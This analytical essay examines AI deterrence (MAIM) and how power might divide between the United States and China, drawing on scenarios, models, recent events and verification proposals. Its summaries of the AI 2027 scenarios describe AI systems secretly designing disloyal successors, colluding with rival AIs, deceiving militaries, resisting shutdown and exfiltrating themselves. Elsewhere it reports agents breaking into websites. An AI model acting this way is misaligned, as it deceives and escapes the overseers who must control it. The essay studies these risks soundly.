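In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American side refuses because it believes it is winning. The model secretly designs a successor that serves the model's goals instead of its makers'. That successor and the leading Chinese AI agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries respond by building huge numbers of robots. In 2029 the two countries make a deal that creates a new AI, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the interests of the American and Chinese AIs. In 2030, once there are enough robots, a biological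 weapons attack kills all humans.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain eventually shuts the model down and builds a less capable one whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so the president forces the other American companies to sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain ends up with half the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent.

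Sabotage works better in this ending, but mainly for the stronger side. Late in 2027, American attacks and the precautions DeepCent has to take against them slow the company by about 25 per cent. By February 2028, OpenBrain has better AI, and the slowdown rises to 40 per cent. Nine months of DeepCent's work then takes fifteen, the same six-month delay that Delaney forecast China would impose on the United States. China also attacks OpenBrain but slows it less. The story illustrates the worry that a leader could use sabotage to keep its rivals behind.

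China considers war and hints that it might use nuclear weapons. The president's AI adviser sets out three choices: restraint, an all-out race or a compromise. The president chooses the race, hoping that China will not fight or that he can still make a deal if it does.

### How the slowdown ending divides power

The United States and China sign a treaty in July 2028, but their AI systems negotiate the terms that matter. DeepCent's AI, which has its own goals and doesn't care about China, secretly offers OpenBrain's AI a bargain. The American side will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent's AI will get the rest. DeepCent's AI will also let the United States replace the Chinese government in return for a few extra per cent of those resources. The public treaty is a cover for this bargain, and both countries install chips that can run only an AI built to enforce it.

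In the story, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party without bloodshed in 2030. China holds elections, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously controlled by the United States. By then the Chinese government has fallen and lost its veto and its share of power, though nobody has fired a missile at it. Ordinary Chinese people may be far richer, since poverty also disappears in developing countries.

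The American victory may also leave power with a small group. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI systems, and the authors leave open whether it eventually hands that power to elected institutions or keeps it permanently.

Two assumptions explain most of this division. One is that AI systems do all the AI research on both sides, so the country with more computing power gradually pulls ahead. The other is that each side's share of resources depends on its strength, as in the bargaining models. Notes to the scenario compare the split to a game-theoretic calculation, and the American side gets more because it is stronger.

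The other assumption is that American engineers regain control of their AI and Chinese engineers do not. If DeepCent's AI had been loyal to Beijing, it would have bargained for China with the same computing power and from much the same position. China might then have kept its government and a minority share of the resources in space. If only the Chinese AI had been loyal, the American AI might have betrayed the United States instead. Because the ending depends on this assumption, it is weak evidence that a trailing state would lose everything. It does show how a state could lose its share through a failure inside its own laboratory, which no threat against a rival's data centres would prevent.

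The authors also set out to write a hopeful second ending, which they found harder than the first because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position. They call its technical assumptions optimistic. Human survival in this ending therefore partly reflects their aim of writing a hopeful outcome, as well as their expectations.

### Changing the assumptions

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tests how much the earlier story depends on its starting conditions, keeping the dates but making two main changes. Three American companies are close competitors, and OpenBrain's disloyal model resists when it expects to be shut down. The model lets Chinese hackers steal it, and by November 2027 China is ahead of the United States for the first time. The model then releases itself on the internet and offers its help to the leaders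 of several dozen countries that fear American domination.

Stealing a model usually helps a trailing state catch up, but here it backfires because the stolen AI has plans of its own. By the time DeepCent freezes its copies after a few weeks, the model has allied with the main Chinese AI and sent copies of itself elsewhere.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes a treaty-enforcing AI that limits OpenBrain's former model to 25 per cent of the resources in space and the Chinese AI to 50 per cent. If both used their full allowance, humans would distribute the remaining quarter. On this reading, several powers keep fixed shares for a very long time, but the two largest are AI systems rather than states.

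In 2026, the AI 2027 team also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they want to happen. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway recursions, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly. This outcome is much closer to a stable division of power among several states than either earlier ending, but only because both superpowers agree to the deal at the start.

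Even under this plan, countries' shares of output could change. Rodriguez and Cox describe growth so fast that the economy roughly doubles every year. If one of two equal economies doubled every year and the other grew by 80 per cent a year, the faster one would produce 74 per cent of their combined output after ten years. The deal would have to address that difference, or the slower country might regret signing it.

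### A model in which leads only grow

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a more abstract paper from the AI company Conjecture, predicts what superpowers and middle powers would do if countries failed to coordinate to prevent dangerous AI. It assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines which countries succeed. Once AI has automated most of the important work in AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive.

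On those assumptions, a leading superpower has every reason to keep developing its AI. A trailing superpower has to stop the leader early or accept defeat, because waiting makes its position worse. Middle powers have fewer choices. The leading AI companies are based in the superpowers, and if they automate much of a middle power's economy, its government loses diplomatic leverage even if nobody attacks it. In the model, a middle power therefore has little prospect of keeping its share of power by waiting for the superpowers to deter each other.

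Much here depends on the claim that a leader's advantage can only grow, which doesn't follow just because better AI improves faster. In an invented example, state A's AI has a capability of 4 and state B's has a capability of 1. Each improves at a rate of *xᵇ* units a year, where *x* is its current capability and *b* measures how strongly capability speeds up research. The table shows where each state stands half a year later.

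| Value of *b* | A's capability as a multiple of B's | Gap between them, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Start, in every case | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 14.2 |

A's AI improves faster in every row, and the gap in units widens. But A's relative lead shrinks in the first case, stays the same in the second and grows only in the third. Copying or theft would reduce it. Whether the gap or the relative lead matters depends on what AI does in a war. If a fixed gap in capability allowed A to disarm B, A would eventually win in all three cases. If A needed to be ten times as capable as B, it might never reach that lead in the first two.

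The model treats AI as the single decisive factor, which also conflicts with Fearon's argument that factories and military organisations would slow down even a brilliant weapons designer. If the model's assumptions hold, the likely outcomes are dominance, war or an agreement. Those assumptions leave almost no room for a long, uneventful standoff, so the lack of one in its results is not independent evidence against MAIM.

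### How much the rules decide

The works differ in how much freedom they give their players, and therefore in how much each outcome can teach.

| Exercise | Who ends up with power | What its makers decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Paths vary widely, and trailing governments sometimes attack | The roles and the choices open to players |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two AI systems, after human extinction | The Americans keep using a disloyal AI |
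| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The United States, or a small group within it, and a disloyal Chinese AI | Only the Americans regain control of their AI |
| Conjecture's model | The leading state, unless a rival stops it or it loses control | Countries don't coordinate, and leads only grow |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Several countries and companies | Both superpowers accept a verified slowdown |

Intelligence Rising is the best evidence here about willingness to attack, because its players could have chosen otherwise. It supports MAIM's forecast that some trailing governments would use force. The written scenarios are more useful for finding what the theory leaves out. In *AI 2027*, for example, the United States and China could have reached a balance in computing power and cyberattacks and still lost control of the outcome to their own AI systems.

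Neither ending of *AI 2027* covers the case that matters most for a trailing state's share, in which both countries control their AI, progress takes decades and each can still sabotage the other. Players could test part of this case by repeating one game with different growth rates. If the trailing team kept blocking recursions but accepted a smaller share each time its rival grew a little faster, the result would match the slow decline that the bargaining models predict. An attack while the gap was still small would suggest that those models underestimate how much governments care about relative power.

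## Present-day evidence on AI leads, vulnerability and state conduct

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. If they are right, frontier AI projects, which build the most capable systems, should be vulnerable to attack, and governments should behave as though a bid for dominance would provoke one. By late November 2026, more than a year and a half later, there was good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but very little sign that any government expected automated AI research to provoke sabotage.

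### How far behind China is

President Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, both say the United States leads in AI, though both have political reasons to say so. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reported that Bessent called the American lead obvious and that Trump put China second, with no other country close.

At the start of 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It compared the models on a scale that combines many different tests.

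The gap in hardware looks wider. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Epoch's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found about 75 per cent of their performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are a rough guide, because the survey covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power and companies have built much more since.

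Copying probably helps explain how a country with so much less hardware stays within seven months of the leader. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the answers of Western models. They also cite estimates that American and allied control over the essential inputs to AI has a half-life of five to ten years, which would leave between a quarter and a half of that control after a decade. Dodge and Hochberg say an AI model largely wrote the section containing both claims, so the claims need checking elsewhere. But they fit the earlier argument that a trailing state can keep up for as long as copying works.

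If copying stopped working, the hardware gap would matter much more, because a state with a fifth of the chips could run only a fifth as many automated researchers.

### What a few months' lead is worth

At today's pace, a seven-month lead in AI models gives a country a fairly small advantage. Armies and factories often take years to adopt a new tool, so a state that adopts quickly can make up for starting with a slightly worse model. The same lead could be decisive once AI systems do most AI research.

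In September 2026, the American developer Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI, another American developer, said it had built an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

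Neither company had started an intelligence recursion, which requires fully autonomous research. The share of work left to people greatly affects the speed of research. Suppose a project's tasks must be done in sequence, AI finishes its share instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work, the project runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast as it would without AI. The last column of the table shows how long a leader's progress over seven months would have taken at the old pace.

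| Share of the work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up | Progress in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | About 9 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 14 months |
| 90% | 10 times | Nearly 6 years |
| 99% | 100 times | About 58 years |

Raising the share from 26 to 50 per cent adds about five months to the value of the lead, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent adds more than fifty years. A rival that waited until the reported share looked alarming might therefore have little time left, with most of the acceleration still to come.

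Real figures would be lower than those in the table's lower rows, because experiments take time on scarce chips however quickly an AI system designs them. The rating that Claude "leads" a quarter of the work also doesn't mean it does that quarter alone, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. But the calculation gives a reason to doubt that a redline at full automation would leave rivals enough warning.

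These announcements also bear on the worry that rivals could not see a recursion coming. Anthropic published the figure showing that its automation had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year, so Chinese intelligence could learn this without a spy. But such disclosure is voluntary. A company could stop reporting just as the figure became important, or its government could order it to stop, and outsiders cannot easily check the figures it does publish.

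### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

No state is publicly known to have physically attacked a frontier AI project. The closest case is Iran's attack on commercial data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second bombing campaign against it. The data centres belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to businesses and governments. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it.

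The strikes damaged buildings, cut off power and started fires, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. Banking apps and company services in the region went down, but AP found only localised and limited disruption overall.

Recovery has been slow. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, said that a damaged facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline after more than six months, and that Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers will never get their data back. The delay may overstate the damage one drone can do, because Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* describes a later missile strike on the Bahrain site,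 which Iranian state media claimed was destroyed, and a company has little reason to hurry repairs in a place that its enemy may hit again.

Even so, the attack supports the claim that data centres are physically fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that nobody could defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, but Iran did lasting damage with drones. The guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites are meant to stop intruders. Mike Chapple, an IT specialist at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that data centres are also hard to hide. AI sites now under construction tend to be much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

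A data centre can stay offline for six months without delaying its customers' work by six months, though. AWS told its customers to move to other regions, and it builds each region with at least three separate zones so that others can take over when one fails. A developer training a single model at one very large site would find it harder to move, because few other sites have enough suitable chips. The delay to a frontier project would therefore depend on how much spare capacity its owner could find elsewhere.

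The strikes seem to have changed where companies want to build. The Emirates had planned a five-gigawatt AI complex, which would cost at least $250 billion at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. OpenAI was going to take a fifth of it but had not signed a lease by September, though the war may not be the only reason. Emirati officials have suggested building underground and placing anti-drone defences beside the computers. If investors choose Texas over Abu Dhabi, Iran's attack will have moved AI development to places that are harder for Iran to reach without slowing it much, and the Emirates will lose the most even though it threatened nobody with superintelligence.

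This case is weaker evidence that a state would attack to prevent a rival's dominance. Iran was already at war and being bombed, so it had much less to fear from escalation than a state at peace would. Its drone attacks, like the missiles Iraq fired at Dimona in 1991, show what a weaker state will do during a war, but not whether it would start one over a research project.

Remote attacks are less likely to start a war, but outsiders have less evidence about them. Dodge and Hochberg describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used one of Anthropic's tools to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. It targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into roughly four. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and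 web browser. AI companies use this software, so the low security ratings Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave them were probably not too pessimistic.

The Mythos result also suggests that vulnerability may not stay mutual. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access, which let them begin repairs before others could find the same flaws. If the best models keep finding flaws first, the leading state can protect its own laboratories sooner and, if it chooses, exploit the flaws that remain in its rival's laboratories. A Chinese laboratory could then be much more exposed than an American one, although both began with equally poor security.

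### Which states could stop a frontier project

Governments keep their plans for sabotage secret, so any list of states capable of it has to be based on what they have done elsewhere. Russia belongs on the list. The United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malicious software that did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017, and Russian missiles can reach any data centre in America or China. North Korea has hacked foreign companies and tested missiles with enough range to hit the American mainland. The table lists each state's capacity for sabotage and its prospects in AI, both judged from public evidence.

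| State | Ability to sabotage a project in the United States or China | Its own position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong against China | Leads in models and chips |
| China | Strong against the United States | Second, with a larger gap in chips than in models |
| Russia | Probably strong | Far behind both |
| North Korea | Possible, at great risk to itself | Far behind both |
| Iran | Proven only within its own region | Far behind both |
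| Britain, France and Israel | Probably considerable, though all three are close partners of the United States | Rely heavily on American chips |
| United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Brazil | Slight | Rely on access to American chips |

On this reading, three or four rival states might have some kind of veto, but only two have a realistic chance of a large share of AI-based power. A working MAIM regime would therefore look bipolar economically, though its crises would involve somewhat more states. Most countries would have neither a veto nor a large share of power.

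Russia could try to use its veto to demand chips or money in return for leaving a project alone. It has at least some access to the American and Chinese leaders. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. But Russia's threats become less believable the more carrying them out would endanger its own survival, and paying Moscow would give other states a reason to make threats of their own.

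Trade rules already show the weakness of the middle powers. On 16 November, the American government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through foreign data centres, and that companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. A Malaysian company could therefore lose chips because of a rivalry Malaysia has no part in, while an American company could keep building there.

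### What the two governments have agreed

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly declared automated AI research a redline or threatened to sabotage a project that crossed it. Neither has published a military doctrine that assigns its forces to prevent a rival's intelligence recursion. Their public discussions have been about accidents, weapons and trade.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House referred to "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government referred to AI. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name of the dialogue does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over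 systems vastly better than humans.

China and the United States signed no formal AI agreement at that summit, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. They did promise to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid miscalculation, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft.

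Chinese officials said that the first US-China exchange on AI took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and the vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Governments that thought they might soon have to attack each other's data centres would probably want to include defence officials. But Bessent and He already had a working relationship, and governments often give a new subject to whichever channel works best.

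A trade dispute over soybeans or chips could interrupt the AI talks, even if both governments still found them useful, because the same series of summits also deals with trade. The summits produced tariff reductions and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What came of the November exchange

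Bessent described his hopes for the next round on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods of testing models and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

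The status of this understanding is uncertain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader version from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how anyone would check compliance.

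Even a detailed version of the understanding would not address the central problem of MAIM, because it would not limit how far one country's AI can pull ahead of the other's. A laboratory could automate all of its research while soldiers still approved every missile launch. The understanding might still make a sudden war less likely.

The official dialogue promised for November was separate from the leaders' meeting. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, said that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by Gilad Abiri in a Chinese business publication, still listed it as forthcoming. Abiri suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Like Bessent's exchange of testing methods, this would make individual models safer but would not address the balance of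 power between states.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve discussions. But he considers any kind of AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The incident channel could still help with one of the dangers that critics of MAIM describe. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A working channel would at least let them try to give that assurance. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same Straits Times article, said much would depend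 on how the governments define an incident and who answers the call.

The channel would be less useful after real sabotage. A government that had damaged a rival's training run would have strong reason to call it an accident or deny knowledge of it, and an innocent government would give the same denial. Officials could tell the two apart only with independent evidence, such as technical logs that both sides trusted.

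### Competition over chips

The most direct public threat of late 2026 concerned trade. Within a day of the United States tightening its chip rules on 16 November, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rules took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Chinese officials had made no public threat over Anthropic's report that AI was taking on more of the company's research.

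American policy openly aims to preserve a lead. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, and Trump has suggested that they might get the company's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once these are no longer the most advanced. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own supply. If that effort succeeds, it will increase China's share of power more than the ability to disable an American data centre would.

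Officials in Washington also talk as if they can win. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. These remarks suggest that both men see a great deal to gain from AI, as MAIM assumes, but not that either expects China to sabotage American laboratories for pursuing it. On 30 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

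Dodge and Hochberg would go further and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, software, cloud access and talent. They expect China to cheat on any agreement and to use it to slow everyone else while China catches up. Their policy would weaken a trailing state without sabotage. It would also give that state a stronger reason to attack while it still could, a danger they don't discuss.

### How to interpret the silence

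The lack of any declared redline has at least three possible explanations. The first is that states are acting in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when the software has no bugs, so a company might blame a sabotaged run on chance or on its own engineers. The public knows about Chinese espionage with AI tools only because Anthropic noticed it and chose to disclose it. A government might also have warned its rival privately, and outsiders would see nothing unusual.

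Officials may instead doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would let one state dominate the others. A government with those doubts would treat AI as a matter of exports, cybercrime and better weapons, as both governments mostly do in public. Such doubts would also explain why trade officials lead the talks. The doubts are harder to reconcile with Trump's remark about winning, although politicians have said similar things about many technologies.

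The remaining possibility is that rivals do care, but nobody has yet done anything they would refuse to accept. People still supervise the research at Anthropic and set priorities at OpenAI. A Chinese official who fully agreed with the 2025 paper could have read both announcements in September and decided to wait.

A state's silence is weak evidence about whether it intends to sabotage, because a state with such plans would probably stay quiet at this stage too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state with such plans would say nothing in public 80 per cent of the time and a state without them 95 per cent of the time. An observer who initially put the chance of secret plans at 50 per cent would lower it only to about 46 per cent after hearing nothing.

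These explanations should become easier to tell apart as automation advances. If rivals are waiting for a redline, they should issue more warnings and spy more as the human share of research shrinks. If governments are sceptical, they would keep arguing about chip licences even after a laboratory reported that AI led 90 per cent of its work. Secret sabotage is the hardest explanation to confirm, but a long campaign would probably lead to some arrests, expulsions or unexplained failures.

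Silence is more damaging to the claim that MAIM deterrence already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it and know that the other does. American leaders who say they must stay ahead, and mention no penalty for trying, do not appear to know that rivals are ready to attack. A secret campaign might slow their laboratories, but it would not persuade them to hold back.

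## Proposals for turning a standoff into a lasting settlement

The talks between the United States and China in late 2026 were about incident alerts and ways of testing AI models. MAIM's proponents hope for a far more ambitious settlement, in which states inspect each other's data centres, supervise a recursion together and divide what it produces. If states can't reach such an agreement or make it last, MAIM at best postpones the decline of a trailing state. Nobody has tried any of the proposals below, so they are better evidence of what a settlement would need to contain and where it might fail than of whether governments would sign one.

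### Inspections and AI verifiers

During a standoff, a state that wants to keep developing AI has reason to show its rivals that a project is harmless, since they might otherwise sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, explains in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues how inspectors could begin with hardware. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors could compare what a country's chips could have done with what their owners said they did, and look for unexplained "dark compute". The unexplained amount would have to be very small, since a recursion might one day need only a tiny fraction of a country's chips.

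Brundage accepts that counting chips is not enough. A company may control a data centre in another country, and outsiders can't easily tell what a chip is doing. To find out, inspectors would probably have to look at code and data that the owner wants to keep secret.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume, think this problem puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's tanks and aircraft. But civilian and military AI use much the same technology, so an inspector who learned enough to check compliance could also learn about the host's weapons and its most valuable companies. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed.

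Hendrycks and colleagues propose to avoid this by using an AI system as the inspector. It would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the site was complying. Each yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, so a thousand inspections would reveal at most a thousand bits, about as much as a short sentence, while a large AI model takes up trillions of bits.

Both sides would still have to trust the verifier. The host would want proof that the verifier could not secretly send out more than its verdict, and the rival would want proof that the code the verifier examined was the code running on the chips. Engineers from both countries could build the verifier together from parts that each side could test. If that worked, it would answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, but Brundage points out that earlier arms control agreements took years of research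 and negotiation.

### Joint off-switches

Inspections can reveal that a rival is cheating, but they don't stop its project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches as a multilateral form of sabotage. In one possible design, advanced chips would need a new digital permit from each participating government every few weeks and would shut down if any permit were missing. A trailing state could then halt a project without hacking it or firing missiles, and the leading state would have accepted its right to do so.

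The value of that right would depend on the rules for using the switch. If every government had to agree before the chips stopped, the leading state could protect its own project by refusing. If any government could stop them alone, mistakes and blackmail would be more common. Suppose each government had a 2 per cent chance a year of stopping the chips without good reason. The chance of at least one unjustified stop would be about 4 per cent a year with two governments and about 18 per cent with ten. A state that used little AI could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute, because it would lose less from one than its rivals would.

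Brundage describes a different kind of switch, which would let an exporter disable its chips remotely if the buyer broke the rules. The United States could use this against countries that buy American chips without being subject to it itself. That would strengthen the leading state's position, and China could escape the switch by making its own chips. To protect China's veto, a switch would have to cover American data centres too.

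### A slow recursion

With inspections and switches in place, states could attempt a recursion together. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine this happening after AI has made countries richer and relations have improved. They acknowledge that meaningful human inspection would slow it greatly.

This slowness would help protect the trailing state. Suppose a full recursion made AI systems 1,000 times as productive at research, and supervisors divided it into ten stages with a check after each. Each stage would roughly double productivity, so a state that cheated between two checks might gain a twofold lead instead of a thousandfold one. The bargaining models suggest that rivals can compensate each other more easily for small shifts in power than for large ones. If each check took six months, the recursion would take at least five years, and neither state could be allowed to run a faster one in secret.

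The authors also want the tolerated risk of disaster from a recursion to be close to three in a million, the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test. Testing alone could hardly justify such confidence. Even a million independent trials without a failure would only just show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below three in a million. Compton's colleagues could rely on calculations from well-understood physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. States that insisted on this standard might have to wait much longer than the "some years" for which Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to hold.

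### When the power to stop the project runs out

The hardest part of the plan comes after the recursion succeeds. Until then, a trailing state can hold out for a good deal because it can stop the project. Afterwards, the leading state may be able to secure its data centres, replace any chips its rival can switch off and develop weapons that weaken the rival's other threats, leaving the trailing state to rely on a promise it can no longer enforce.

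Suppose states A and B together produce 10 units of output a year during the standoff, and B gets 4. A recursion in A would raise the total to 100, and A promises B 40. Suppose also that whoever controls the superintelligence controls all of this output, and that A will keep giving B only as much as B could still make A lose by retaliating.

| Damage B could still do to A each year | What B would really receive | B's choice before the recursion |
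|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Blocks it and keeps 4 out of 10 |
| 15 | 15 out of 100 | Accepts, but its share falls from 40% to 15% |
| 40 | 40 out of 100 | Accepts and keeps its share |

In the first row, both states miss out on an enormous gain because A can't make its promise believable. In the second, B becomes almost four times as rich but much weaker relative to A. If nuclear weapons protected B's existing output, as Fearon's argument suggests they might, B could agree to the recursion without risking its survival. But it would be sure of keeping only its original 4 units, or 4 per cent of the new total.

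Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a similar danger within countries, where sharing the wealth from automation may not last if governments can later withhold it. They also say states will break treaties without a threat of force behind them. By their reasoning, a benefit-sharing agreement would be least secure after the recursion had succeeded, when B's threat was weakest.

### What could replace the threat of sabotage

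One answer is to give each citizen power as well as income. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a government could give every person a digital key to some of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. States could adapt this idea. If state B held the keys to 40 per cent of the chips in a joint project, state A couldn't use those chips without B's consent. This would work only as long as A couldn't break the locks or build new chips without them, and a superintelligence might make both easy.

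The two states could instead control the superintelligence jointly, by designing it to take important actions only with the consent of both. B wouldn't have to trust A to keep its promises, because the AI would refuse to help A break them. But B would need to be certain that A's engineers hadn't given the system a secret loyalty. The two governments would also need a way to settle disagreements, since either could block any important action by withholding consent. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a jointly installed AI enforces the treaty, but the countries' AI systems have secretly agreed with each other on the treaty's real terms.

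A could also transfer assets to B before the recursion began. If B received enough chips, power stations and factories to produce 40 per cent of the eventual output on its own territory, it would depend much less on A's goodwill. But B might take the assets and then block the recursion anyway, or demand more. To limit this risk, A could transfer the assets in stages, with B letting the recursion advance a little after each transfer, so that neither state had much to lose at any one time.

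Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues helps explain why this is difficult. He thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. A would therefore prefer payments it could stop if B cheated, but B would prefer assets A couldn't take back, because B worries that A will cheat.

Equal access to the finished system would be simpler. Each country would receive a copy and run it on its own chips, so neither could withhold it from the other. But if B had fewer chips, it would also need a transfer of hardware to preserve its share. A second copy would also give thieves another place to steal the system from, and either country could use its copy to start another, unsupervised recursion.

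A permanent off-switch would preserve B's original leverage. Every future chip able to run a superintelligence would need the switch, including chips that the superintelligence had designed. B would also become less willing to use the switch as B's hospitals, factories and power grid came to depend on the system. If B would lose 30 units a year by shutting down the superintelligence and A was withholding only 10, A could reasonably expect B to tolerate the smaller loss.

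None of these arrangements is clearly strong enough alone. A transfer of chips before the recursion seems the most reliable, because B would hold something useful even if the rest of the agreement failed. It would also require the largest concession from a leading state, which would have to strengthen a rival that could still sabotage it.

### An international halt

The states could avoid dividing a superintelligence by agreeing not to build one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from advancing until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

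The draft would ban training a new AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴, but could do anything smaller freely. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴, would have exceeded the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

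If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the prohibited level, while a thousand hidden chips would need about twelve days. Inspectors could therefore overlook many small groups of chips without much danger, but they would have to find almost every large one.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits over time. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations in ten years what takes about 10²⁷ today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Compliance with research restrictions would be harder to verify than compliance with a limit on chips, because a few people can develop an algorithm without a data centre.

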